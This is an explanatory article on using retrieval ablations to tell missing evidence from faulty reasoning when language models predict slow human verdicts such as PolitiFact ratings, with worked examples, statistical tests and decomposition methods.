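# Retrieval ablations: telling missing information from faulty reasoning when a model predicts slow human verdicts

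## Slow human verdicts and two reasons a predictor misses them

Some human judgments take hours or days. A fact-checker interviews people and searches records before rating a politician's statement, and a jury or medical panel hears evidence and debates it before reaching a conclusion. Because these judgments are slow and expensive, researchers test whether language models (programs that learn from large collections of text to answer questions in prose) can predict them. The models are often wrong, and a retrieval ablation is an experiment that looks for the cause. Researchers ask the same model the same questions several times, changing only the evidence it receives, and compare its answers with the human judgments. If the model corrects a wrong answer when given the right documents, it had lacked information, but if the answer is still wrong, the model is probably reasoning badly from those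 documents.

### One claim about the Massachusetts budget

In May 2012 Mitt Romney, then running for US president, told a television interviewer that as governor of Massachusetts he had "actually cut" the state's government, not just slowed its growth. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates statements on a six-step scale from True to Pants on Fire, rated the claim False. *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor* (Jacobson, 2012) lists six interviews among its sources and bases the verdict on figures for total state spending from the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation. Spending rose about 24%, from $22.47 billion in fiscal 2002, the last year before Romney had any influence on the budget, to $27.92 billion in fiscal 2007, the last year he had any.

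A model that has never seen those figures has to guess, perhaps from how politicians usually talk about their budgets, and it may guess right.

A model that has the figures can still predict the wrong verdict. Jacobson also reports that spending adjusted for inflation fell by about three-tenths of 1 percent over the five years. An economist might well prefer the adjusted series, but Jacobson used unadjusted dollars because Romney had claimed a cut without any qualification. If a model used the adjusted series and answered Mostly True, its numbers would be correct but its interpretation of the claim would differ from PolitiFact's.

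PolitiFact's own writers have read this history differently. Nine months earlier, Rogers (2011), in *Mitt Romney said as governor he built a Massachusetts rainy day fund*, gave a Mostly True to a statement in which Romney also said that he had cut state spending. The two ratings do not contradict each other outright, because that statement also covered the state's reserve fund, and the records supported him on that point. But Rogers used financial statements that the Romney campaign had pointed him to, which showed a cut of slightly more than 1 percent for the 2004 budget year, while Jacobson's figures show spending about 1 percent higher in fiscal 2004 than in 2003. Which set of accounts a model finds could decide its answer before it does any reasoning.

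### Terms

A *slow verdict* is a human judgment reached after research, reasoning or discussion. The *deliberator* is the person or panel that reaches it, and the *predictor* is the model that tries to reproduce it. For a PolitiFact rating, the deliberator is a reporter and several editors. The research takes hours, a few days or longer, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia's Truth-O-Meter work?* Nieman Lab (2012), whose reporter sat in on four rulings, describes three editors going through a fixed set of questions: whether the claim is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker has proved it, and how PolitiFact handled similar claims before.

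An *information gap* is disagreement that would disappear if the predictor had the relevant evidence. A *reasoning gap* is disagreement that remains because the predictor draws a different conclusion from sufficient evidence, meaning enough for a competent reader to reach the verdict without further facts. A reasoning gap can come from misreading a table or from a defensible preference for inflation-adjusted dollars, so the term does not imply that the predictor is wrong.

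Predictors usually get their evidence by retrieval. A search system compares a query, often just the claim itself, with the passages in a collection and returns a ranked list. It then passes a short packet of passages from that list to the model, which reads them and gives its verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker built for its experiments, in which each search returns at most 40 candidates and the packet holds at most eight. A decisive passage can be lost at either step. The paper gives the example of an invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Checking it requires one passage that names Mira as the founder, another that gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third that places Alder in France. The third passage shares no content word with the claim except "France", so a search that uses the claim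 as its query may never return it.

The ablation compares three conditions. In the *no-evidence condition*, the predictor is given only the question or claim and relies on its training. In the *retrieved-evidence condition*, it is also given what a search system finds. In the *gold-evidence condition*, it is given the evidence the deliberator is recorded as using, which for the Romney claim means Jacobson's spending figures and interviews. The difference in agreement rate between two conditions gives a first estimate of each gap.

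DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, with PolitiFact ratings as the target. They gave models the claim alone, the claim with web search, and the claim with summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. A gold-evidence condition has to leave out the verdict, but these summaries included PolitiFact's, so a model could copy the rating without weighing the evidence.

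It also depends on a record that is rarely complete. In one of the rulings that Nieman Lab watched, editors judged a congressman's tweet that 83% of doctors had considered leaving the profession because of the 2010 health care law. They compared it with an earlier ruling on a similar claim by the broadcaster Glenn Beck. *GOP lawmaker Jeff Duncan repeats survey finding that 83 percent of doctors* (Jacobson, 2012), the published article, lists the Beck ruling among its sources but never discusses it in the text. A predictor given only the text would lack a precedent that the editors had consulted, and an experimenter would be inclined to attribute the resulting miss to faulty reasoning.

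### Where the prediction problem comes from

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), at the University of Oxford and the research organisation Ought, framed the prediction of slow verdicts as a machine-learning problem. Training data was slow to collect, since a single label could take five hours of research and deliberation, according to an estimate on the project's web page (Ought, *Predicting Slow Judgments*). They therefore proposed collecting many quick guesses and few slow judgments, and having an algorithm learn when a quick guess is a good substitute for a slow judgment. They were interested in AI systems that take the actions a person would approve of after long thought. In his slides for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans argues that a system built to satisfy easily collected signals such as snap judgments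 might do well at first but would eventually drift away from what people want on reflection.

The team designed two tasks, Fermi and PolitiFact. In the Fermi task, named for Fermi estimation (rough calculation), people judged whether one quantity is smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the PolitiFact task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and they could search the web. Participants answered with a probability between 0 and 1 and could revise it as they got more time. For each PolitiFact statement, they had 30 seconds for a fast judgment, another 90 for a medium one and another 360 for a slow one, eight minutes in all. The corresponding Fermi periods were 15, 60 and 180 seconds.

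Volunteers recruited through social media gave 7,974 judgments on 1,769 PolitiFact statements and 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions. In each task, the median volunteer answered five questions.

The target was each volunteer's own slow judgment, and PolitiFact's rating served only as the correct answer. In a footnote, Evans and colleagues describe the rating as an especially slow expert judgment that one could also try to predict, and say that they did not try. The slow judgments in their experiment therefore come from amateurs with a search engine and at most eight minutes, so the results are limited evidence about professional panels.

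Slow judgments in the dataset were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had hoped. The pilot study in Evans's slides, with paid participants and different time limits, had already suggested this: the share of correct answers on PolitiFact statements rose only from 56% for the quickest judgments to 65% for the slowest, and even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. In the main study, the team could not tell differences in volunteers' skill from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms could not learn from the wording which questions people would find hard. The best method on PolitiFact statements was a regression that pooled everybody's judgments on the same statement, without using the statement's text or who was answering.

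Some of this is out of date. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, but found it hard to train them on so little data without overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training examples). The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested could rate claims without any training on the task. But better models don't solve the problem of slow judgments that barely differ from fast ones.

### The clairvoyant baselines

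Evans and colleagues included two predictors with access to the correct answer to find out how much a better grasp of the facts could help. This was an early oracle test, in which the experimenter gives a model information it would not normally have and measures the remaining error. The "Clairvoyant" model predicts that every volunteer gives the correct answer with full confidence. "Clairvoyant Mean" predicts the average probability that volunteers gave, with one average for true statements and another for false ones. The measure is mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, averaged over the test set.

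| Predictor | PolitiFact | Fermi |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant (the truth, with full confidence) | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best ordinary method (the pooled regression, with all slow training judgments) | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Clairvoyant Mean (average human answer, given the truth) | 0.112 | 0.111 |

Clairvoyant, a predictor given the truth of each statement but no information about people, did much worse than a constant guess that used no information. Confident predictions produce large squared errors when people are hesitant. If a volunteer gives 60% to a true statement, Clairvoyant's prediction of 100% has an error of 0.16, while the constant guess has an error of 0.01.

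The published figures also reveal how the volunteers did. Write *h* for a volunteer's probability, *y* for the correct answer (1 or 0), and *c* for the probability that the volunteer placed on the correct answer. Expanding the square gives

mean (*h* − *y*)² = mean (*h* − 0.5)² + 0.25 − (mean *c* − 0.5).

Substituting 0.242 on the left and 0.137 for the first term on the right gives a mean of about 0.645 for *c*. So after up to eight minutes with a search engine, volunteers on average put roughly 65% on PolitiFact's side of the question. Because squared distance is the same in both directions, 0.242 is also the volunteers' own error against PolitiFact's answer, hardly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. For the error to be this high when the average is 65%, many volunteers must have been confident in the wrong answer.

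Clairvoyant Mean allows for all this and has the lowest error on PolitiFact, but it removes less than a fifth of the error of the constant guess and only slightly outperforms the pooled regression. The remaining error comes from variation between people and between statements that the truth alone does not explain. On the Fermi task the regression had the lower error, 0.098 against 0.111, so other people's answers to a question predicted a volunteer's answer better than the correct answer did. Evans and colleagues were encouraged by Clairvoyant Mean because it suggested that a model strong enough to work out the truth could improve on the ordinary methods. The PolitiFact results support this, but the Fermi results suggest that such a model would also need to know what people tend to get wrong.

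Clairvoyant received the answer and not the evidence, so its score cannot separate an information gap from a reasoning gap. It does show that knowing the truth and predicting a human verdict are different tasks. They differ even when the deliberators are professional fact-checkers, though one would expect them to be closer in that case. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings*, PolitiFact places the burden of proof on the speaker. When Senator Harry Reid said somebody had told him Romney had paid no taxes for ten years, PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire because, as Nieman Lab reports, Reid had no evidence to back it up. A predictor with Romney's tax returns in its packet would still have needed the burden-of-proof rule to predict that rating.

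### Why the cause of a miss matters

Fixing an information gap requires better search, through a larger collection, better queries or a fuller packet. If the gap is in reasoning, the predictor needs a better model or training labels that teach the model how the deliberator reads claims. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that searching again doesn't help if the model has misread a passage it already has, and that no model can make up for a passage the search never found.

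*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) contains a clear case of missing evidence. Three AI agents had to settle a bet on whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. Their packet held ten sources listing confirmed hosts, none of which mentioned Powell. All three agents cited the lists and answered No, but the correct answer was Yes. Further debate could not have helped, and the error was hard to notice because the reasoning was sound and the packet looked substantial. The inflation-adjusted reading of Romney's budget is the opposite case, because more searching would only find more tables.

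Correct answers can also mislead a builder about whether the model had enough information. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text they received did not contain enough to settle the answer. The models also got a sizeable share of questions wrong when the text did contain enough, and the researchers concluded that better retrieval alone would not solve the task.

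A builder also can't borrow the split between the two causes from another system. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) covers six search agents, which are models that run many searches in a row, and attributes 51.6–64.1% of errors to retrieval for five of them. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the agent never retrieved the decisive evidence in only 22.8% of failures. Part of the difference may come from how much the agents search. Within *SearchAuditor*, the share was 29–33% for agents that searched little and 16–19% for those that searched a lot. The collection matters too. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), further gains required better retrieval on one set of questions and better extraction and synthesis on two others. The papers also use different categories, and *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* counts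 some answers with only formatting errors as failures to use the evidence.

These papers deal with questions that have a fixed answer, where a stronger model should misread less. That may not hold for slow verdicts. A stronger model might keep preferring inflation-adjusted dollars, with good arguments, until someone shows it enough of PolitiFact's past rulings. Each label can take up to five hours of human work, so it is worth ruling out a failed search before collecting more labels.

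## Measuring the gaps with no evidence, retrieved evidence and gold evidence

A retrieval ablation measures each gap by subtracting one condition's score from another's. The harder parts are keeping everything except the evidence the same across the three conditions and telling a real difference from chance.

### Running the conditions

1. Choose items that have both a slow verdict and a record of the deliberator's evidence, and use all of them in every condition.
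2. Fix the predictor: the model, its version and settings, the prompt and the list of permitted answers.
3. Fix the packet budget, which is the number and length of passages the model may read, and hold the gold packet to it as well.
4. Take the verdict, and any sentence that gives it away, out of the gold packet.
5. Run the three conditions, repeat at least one of them, and keep the answer to every item. Totals alone can't show which answers changed.

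Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran nearly this experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They used the same prompt throughout and tested the model on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence that annotators found on the web, and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. On AVeriTeC, the model was right on 81.0% of claims when given no evidence, 38.1% when given retrieved passages and 87.3% when given gold evidence.

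### Splitting the distance to full agreement

Let A0, AR and AG be the percentage of items on which the predictor agrees with the slow verdict in the no-evidence, retrieved-evidence and gold-evidence conditions. Let C be the *agreement ceiling*, the highest agreement a predictor could reach given that deliberators themselves vary. The distance from A0 to 100% then splits into four parts:

100 − A0 = (AR − A0) + (AG − AR) + (C − AG) + (100 − C)

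In an invented set of 200 claims, the predictor agrees with a team of fact-checkers on 100 claims with no evidence (A0 = 50%), 124 with retrieved evidence (AR = 62%) and 156 with gold evidence (AG = 78%). A second team, working just as carefully, would repeat the first team's verdict on 188 claims (C = 94%). A real study has to estimate C by having several deliberators judge the same items.

| Part | Formula | Points | Claims |
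|---|---|---|---|
| What retrieval gained | AR − A0 | 12 | 24 |
| What retrieval missed | AG − AR | 16 | 32 |
| Residual disagreement below the ceiling | C − AG | 16 | 32 |
| Variation among deliberators | 100 − C | 6 | 12 |

The equation holds for any four numbers, because AR, AG and C each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It therefore can't show that the labels in the first column are right, and its parts can be negative. In the AVeriTeC experiment, retrieval "gained" −42.9 points and "missed" 49.2. Gold evidence brought the model only four more correct answers out of 63 than the bare claim did, so most of the 49.2 points comes from answers the model got wrong because of the retrieved passages. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, since the model never changed. Better search would certainly have helped, but a model that ignored useless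 passages would also have avoided that loss, without any new evidence.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant documents may not be enough to stop them from lowering its score. *MoNaCo* (2025), a test with questions that need dozens of documents, included such an instruction. Two models still scored well below their no-document scores when given retrieved documents, while gold documents raised both models' scores by about 10 points.

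If AG is higher than C, the packet probably leaks the verdict, or the estimate of C is too low. A predictor that only weighs the evidence should not agree with a panel more often than an equally careful second panel would.

### When the parts measure information and reasoning

AG − AR is an information gap if the gold packet differs from the retrieved one only in containing the evidence that the search missed. But gold packets are often better organised too, which helps with reasoning. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gives an extreme example. Models with every relevant entry in their context answered 14.8% of questions correctly. With a ready-made graph of how the entries depend on one another, the figure was 54.2%. The models without the graph already had all the relevant information, so the 39.4-point difference came from the structure.

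The two conditions may also draw on different collections. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), the gold condition supplied every relevant article plus 20 distractors, while the search had to choose from all 609 articles, and the gaps include this difference, as the paper notes. Usmanova and colleagues compared search results with the annotators' questions and answers. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that annotators' answers in the same dataset can paraphrase the fact-checker's conclusion, so some of the 49 points may come from verdict leakage.

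Leakage raises AG, which makes the information gap look larger and the reasoning gap look smaller. An incomplete record, such as one without the Beck ruling, lowers AG and has the opposite effect.

C − AG is a reasoning gap only if the gold evidence is sufficient and the remaining errors concern what that evidence shows, and many of them do not. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gave models clinical questions along with the case report containing the answer. For several leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 40% of the remaining errors came from doing the wrong task, such as listing several interventions when the task was to name one. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorted 2,588 failures that occurred with the right passage supplied. Refusals made up 24% of them for the largest model in that analysis, and partly matching or wordy answers accounted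 for another 7–8% of errors. A clearer prompt or more lenient scoring might remove some of these errors without improving the model's reasoning.

The labels can also be wrong. Usmanova and colleagues had two AI models examine 40 sampled errors, and both models marked 38% of them as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. The figure is rough because the models agreed with each other only moderately, but it is partly why the team treats differences below about five points as possible label noise.

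Even when all these conditions hold, the gaps depend on each other, because evidence improves predictions more when the predictor can use it.

### Counting repairs and damages

Agreement rates hide what happens to individual claims. When the evidence changes, a *repair* is a claim that goes from wrong to right and a *damage* is one that goes from right to wrong. In the invented example, the change from retrieved to gold evidence produces this table:

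| | Right with gold | Wrong with gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with retrieved | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| Wrong with retrieved | 44 | 32 | 76 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Gold evidence corrects 44 of the 76 errors (58%). It also makes 12 correct verdicts wrong, so the number of errors falls by only 32 (42%).

The 58% is useful to someone reviewing the system's mistakes one at a time, who wants to know how many the predictor would get right with the deliberator's evidence. The 42% also subtracts the errors that the new evidence would introduce, so it is useful to a builder who is thinking of paying for better search. Better search would change the evidence for every claim, including the 124 that the predictor already gets right, and the builder can't limit the change to the claims it would help without knowing the verdicts in advance. Dividing the 16 points that retrieval missed by the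 32 points between AR and the ceiling gives a third figure, 50%, which leaves out disagreement that no predictor could remove. All three are reasonable "information shares", so a paper that reports one should state what it divided by.

Gold evidence can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one when the earlier answer was a lucky guess. A model that had correctly guessed False for Romney's budget claim might switch to Mostly True after seeing the inflation-adjusted figures. The switch would reveal a difference in interpretation between the model and the human judges that the lucky guess had hidden.

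Together, the 32 unrepaired errors and the 12 damages make up the 44 claims of residual disagreement. The ceiling implies that 12 claims' worth of this is variation among deliberators, but not which 12, and they need not be the damaged ones. (Several counts in the example coincide by accident: 32 is also the net change, and 44 is also the number of repairs.)

A repair doesn't prove that missing evidence was the only fault, either. A predictor with half the evidence might have detected that it had too little and searched again. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) compares a search system that keeps an explicit record of each question it has marked as settled with one that doesn't. When the second system answers too early, the analysis generally attributes the error to the missing passage. According to the paper, this may undercount premature answers. Attributing the 44 repairs to missing evidence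 alone may undercount them too.

Some researchers skip the gold run and sort claims by whether the search found all the gold evidence. *RECON* reports such a table alongside its gold condition, and about four in five questions with complete evidence still had wrong answers. Sorting claims this way requires one fewer run, but the questions for which search succeeds may be easier or harder than the rest. The three-condition design instead compares results for the same claims under each condition.

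### Testing whether the difference is chance

If gold evidence made no difference, a claim whose result changed would be as likely to be a repair as a damage, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 56 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 44 to 12. The 144 claims whose result stayed the same drop out. With *b* repairs and *c* damages, the two-sided probability is

*p* = 2 × [sum of (*b* + *c* choose *k*) for *k* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*] / 2^(*b* + *c*)

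which is about 0.00002 here, so chance is a poor explanation.

Small samples are less conclusive. On the 55 ClimateCheck claims, Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 33 with retrieved evidence and on 39 with gold evidence. If gold evidence corrected six answers and spoiled none, *p* is 0.03. If it corrected seven and spoiled one, *p* is 0.07, although the accuracies are the same. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that if ten of a hundred answers change between right and wrong, the test can distinguish the difference from zero only when the net change is at least eight. If 30 answers change, the net change must be at least 12.

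Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious. When they set its false-alarm rate to 5%, the actual rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's *p*-value. In one of their medical examples, 16 changes went in one direction and six in the other, giving a *p*-value of 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with the mid-*p* version. The mid-*p* version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their 9,595 scenarios. Either test is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results.

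Comparing the same claims also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 16-point difference is about 3.6 points when calculated claim by claim, against 4.5 if the two conditions had used separate sets of claims. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs. About 80 claims give an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point gap with this share of changed claims. A five-point gap with the same share needs about 870, more than the 55 to 100 claims per dataset in these fact-checking experiments.

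**Related claims.** The McNemar test assumes that the claims are independent. Suppose the 200 claims came in groups of four, such as four statements about one state budget, and the four always changed together because one table settled them all. The 44 repairs and 12 damages would then amount to 11 repairs and three damages, and *p* would rise from 0.00002 to 0.057.

Real families are less uniform, so experimenters usually resample whole families. They draw families at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set, then recalculate AG − AR. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Pavlíček and colleagues used 10,000 resamples, and in one of their datasets 100 claims belonged to only 43 families. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses a formula instead, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison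 on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes out. For every two items in the same family, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average, then adds these products to the ordinary variance. The correction can change conclusions. When Kotawala grouped questions by subject on one leaderboard, the data could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs of models, up from four without the grouping.

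**The predictor's own variation.** A language model can give different answers to an identical request. According to *evalci* (2026), a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. Pavlíček and colleagues saw verdicts change even with the randomness setting at zero. Running the retrieved-evidence condition twice shows how many "repairs" and "damages" appear when the evidence hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of check a null test.

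Suppose the second run corrects nine of the 76 errors and gets eight of the 124 right answers wrong. Roughly nine of the 44 repairs could then have happened without gold evidence. Subtracting these leaves 35 and lowers the information share based on repairs from 58% to 46%. The share based on the net change barely changes, because random repairs and damages mostly cancel. This is a good reason not to report the 58% without a repeated run.

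Running each condition several times and averaging the results for each claim is better still. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from sampling a particular set of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 points with separate samples and single runs, and 2–4 points with paired questions and averaged runs. Averaging reduces only the prediction noise, so even if a predictor gave the same answers every time, the gap might not be as large on another 200 claims.

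### Choosing a metric

The agreement rates so far have been accuracies, meaning the share of claims the predictor gets right. When one verdict is much more common than the others, a predictor can have high accuracy even if it has learned only to give that verdict. About two thirds of the AVeriTeC claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used in their experiments were labelled "refuted". Their main system's accuracy was 65.0%, while answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%.

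*Balanced accuracy* is the accuracy within each verdict class, averaged over the classes. The same system scored 57.6% on this measure, and the constant answer scored 25%. *Macro F1* also gives each class equal weight, but it penalises overusing a label as well as missing claims that should have it. For each class, it combines how often the label is correct when the predictor uses it with the share of that class's claims that the predictor finds.

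To see how the metric affects the gap, suppose that 160 of the 200 claims are False and 40 are True, and that the predictor must answer True or False. With retrieved evidence, it gets 104 False claims and 20 True claims right. Gold evidence produces a net gain of 32 right answers, which can be divided between False and True claims in different ways.

| Where the 32 extra right answers fall | Gain in accuracy | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain in macro F1 |
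|---|---|---|---|
| All on False claims | 16 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 16 on False claims, 16 on True claims | 16 points | 25 points | 19 points |

The size of these gaps depends on the metric. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between gold and retrieved evidence on ClimateCheck was 10.9 points in accuracy but 3.5 in macro F1. On AVeriTeC, it was 49.2 points in accuracy and 34.6 in macro F1. Compared with no evidence, retrieved evidence lowered the model's accuracy on ClimateCheck by nine points and its macro F1 by less than one.

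Accuracy is useful for splitting the distance because its change equals repairs minus damages, divided by the number of claims. Balanced accuracy should accompany it whenever one verdict dominates. The ceiling must use the same metric as the other three numbers, because two teams of fact-checkers who agree on 94% of claims may agree much less often on the rare verdicts.

### Abstentions

Many predictors may also abstain by answering "not enough information". Suppose the fact-checkers gave a definite verdict on all 200 claims, and the predictor abstained in 40 of its 76 misses with retrieved evidence and 14 of its 44 misses with gold evidence. The information gap then depends on how the experimenter scores abstentions.

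| Treatment of abstentions | AR | AG | AG − AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 62.0% | 78.0% | 16.0 points |
| Half credit | 72.0% | 81.5% | 9.5 points |
| Leave out | 77.5% | 83.9% | 6.4 points |

Leaving abstentions out breaks the design, because AR then covers 160 claims and AG 186, and the extra claims are probably hard. Giving each abstention half credit produces the score expected if the predictor had tossed a coin instead of abstaining. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests AI models that choose the better of two answers, had the same problem with ties. It rejected half credit because that inflates apparent agreement when users need a definite verdict, and scored every answer as right or wrong before running the McNemar test.

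Counting abstentions as errors is the best default for predicting slow verdicts, since an abstention makes no prediction. But it makes a cautious predictor look worse informed than one that guesses. Given a useless packet, the cautious predictor abstains and is marked wrong, while the other is sometimes right by luck. The cautious predictor therefore has a lower AR and a larger information gap, even if both would do equally well with gold evidence. For this reason, the number of abstentions in each condition should appear next to the accuracy.

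A model may reasonably abstain when the retrieved evidence is poor. If it abstains with sufficient gold evidence, there must be another reason, such as a stricter standard of proof than the deliberator's. In *RECON*, a system with retrieval abstained on 47.7% of questions about conflicting sources even though it had the conflicting evidence. Some fact-checkers also use "not enough information" as a verdict. To predict their verdicts, a model needs one option for evidence that doesn't settle the claim and another for declining to answer.

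## Why the shares of information and reasoning depend on each other

The three conditions measure how much evidence helps one predictor. Another model might gain far more from the same packets, so the size of an information gap depends partly on how well the model reasons. To measure this dependence, an experimenter has to run two models, each with and without the evidence.

### Two readers, with and without the evidence

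In this example with invented scores, a weak reader and a strong reader predict the same fact-checkers' verdicts. The readers are two models that differ only in how well they reason.

| | No evidence | Gold evidence | Gain from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reader | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Strong reader | 54% | 84% | 30 points |
| Gain from the stronger reader | 4 points | 24 points | |

The best score is 34 points higher than the worst. A builder who adds the evidence first and then replaces the reader would credit 10 points to evidence and 24 to reasoning. A builder who replaces the reader first would credit 4 points to reasoning and 30 to evidence. Evidence therefore accounts for 29% of the improvement in the first case and 88% in the second, even though the starting and finishing systems are the same.

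Evidence alone adds 10 points and the stronger reader alone adds 4. The other 20 points, which statisticians call the *interaction*, appear only when the builder makes both changes. If the builder makes them one at a time, all 20 points count toward whichever change comes second.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team earns among its members, averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could join. With two orders, evidence gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points and reasoning gets (4 + 24) / 2 = 14. The two shares add up to 34, and both orders count equally. In effect, the rule splits the interaction in half by convention, not because of anything in the scores.

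In this example, evidence adds 10 points to the weak reader's score and 30 to the strong reader's, so the average of 20 matches neither. The average also can't show whether evidence and reader strength interact. If the weak reader scored 70% with evidence and the strong reader scored 64% without it, the Shapley values would still be 20 and 14, but evidence alone would add 20 points to the weak reader's score instead of 10. A paper that reports the average should therefore print all four scores.

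Some claims are predicted correctly only with both changes, while others need just one, no matter which. These two groups push the interaction in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the total. With 100 claims and no damages, the 20-point interaction could mean that 20 claims need both changes, or that 24 need both and four need either one.

In practice, a model that reasons better has usually also learned more facts in training, so some of the 4-point gain without evidence could come from remembered facts. Running one model with a short and a long reasoning limit would better isolate the effect of reasoning, because its training stays the same.

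### The same problem in death rates and wages

Demographers and economists have also faced this problem. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to their age structures and a part due to different death rates at the same age. In 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately used regressions to divide the gap between two groups' average wages into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and experience, and a part due to differences in how much employers pay for those characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two methods give the same results when the outcome is yes or no and every characteristic is categorical.

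Write *x* for a group's average characteristics and *β* for the pay they bring, with subscripts for men (M) and women (F). The wage gap is then

*x*M *β*M − *x*F *β*F = (*x*M − *x*F) *β*F + *x*F (*β*M − *β*F) + (*x*M − *x*F)(*β*M − *β*F)

In a retrieval ablation, evidence corresponds to the characteristics, and the reader's skill corresponds to the pay. The last term is the interaction. The two standard versions of the Oaxaca–Blinder method each add it to one of the other terms, as the builder did by choosing an order. Kitagawa's two-part method uses simple averages of the two groups, which gives the same answer as the Shapley value when there are two factors. Her three-part method reports the interaction separately.

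Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, argues for reporting the interaction separately. If two people can achieve something only together, he writes, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. He also proves that the order in which factors are changed stops mattering only when every interaction is zero. In his analysis of rising income inequality in Germany, changes in labour-market pay accounted for about 35% of the rise on their own, and tax changes for about 25%. Together they accounted for only 48%, because the labour-market changes had left fewer people with enough income to be taxed. The tax share ranged from 13% to 28%, depending on the order.

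Biewen's approach seems better for diagnosing a predictor, because the builder can see from the interaction that one improvement without the other will disappoint. The Shapley value is more useful when there are many factors and the list of interactions gets long. A builder who has to choose an order can take the one that matches the actual plan. For example, if the model can't change for a year, only the weak reader's 10 points matter. Biewen cites a similar point by the sociologists Jones and Kelley, who noted that one order corresponds to ending wage discrimination by raising women's pay and the other to ending it by lowering men's.

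The wage studies also have a counterpart to residual disagreement, which is the "unexplained" part of the wage gap. *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes that the unexplained part in its own Oaxaca–Blinder analysis includes unobserved factors. In wage studies, economists have often attributed this part to discrimination, much as an experimenter might attribute residual disagreement to bad reasoning.

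### Finding evidence takes reasoning

In the two-by-two example, the experimenter supplies the evidence. A predictor that searches for itself has to reason before it has anything to read.

Choosing a query takes inference. In a hypothetical example, a predictor checking the claim that Acme's founder was born in France can look up the founder, then her birthplace, and then the country where that town is located. A predictor that searches only for the wording of the claim will probably fail, even with the same collection and search engine.

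A predictor also has to judge its sources. When checking Romney's budget claim, it might find both the financial statements his campaign recommended and the Taxpayers Foundation's totals, and it would have to work out which covers the spending he meant. Then it has to decide when to stop searching. The agents that settled the bet on Glen Powell might have searched again if they had checked whether their lists of hosts covered the whole season.

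In all these cases the gold packet would repair the error, so AG − AR counts the error as an information gap. The predictor did lack that information, but AG − AR doesn't explain why. If the predictor searched with the wrong query, a larger collection would do little, while a better model might solve the problem with the same search engine.

One way to separate search failures from reasoning failures is to save each model's packet of retrieved documents and swap them. If the strong model is right with its own packet and wrong with the weak model's, the weak model's search was at fault. If the weak model is still wrong with the strong model's packet, it also has trouble reasoning from the documents. The swap puts the second model at a slight disadvantage because it isn't told why the first model looked for each document.

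### Working out a fact without seeing it

A strong reader may also need less evidence. Given only Romney's claim, a model could reason that prices rose during his term and that state budgets rarely shrink in unadjusted dollars, so total spending had probably gone up. It would answer False without seeing any budget figures. Its information gap for that claim would be zero, though a weaker reader might need the Taxpayers Foundation's table. When reasoning can replace evidence like this, the interaction is negative, as with the German taxes.

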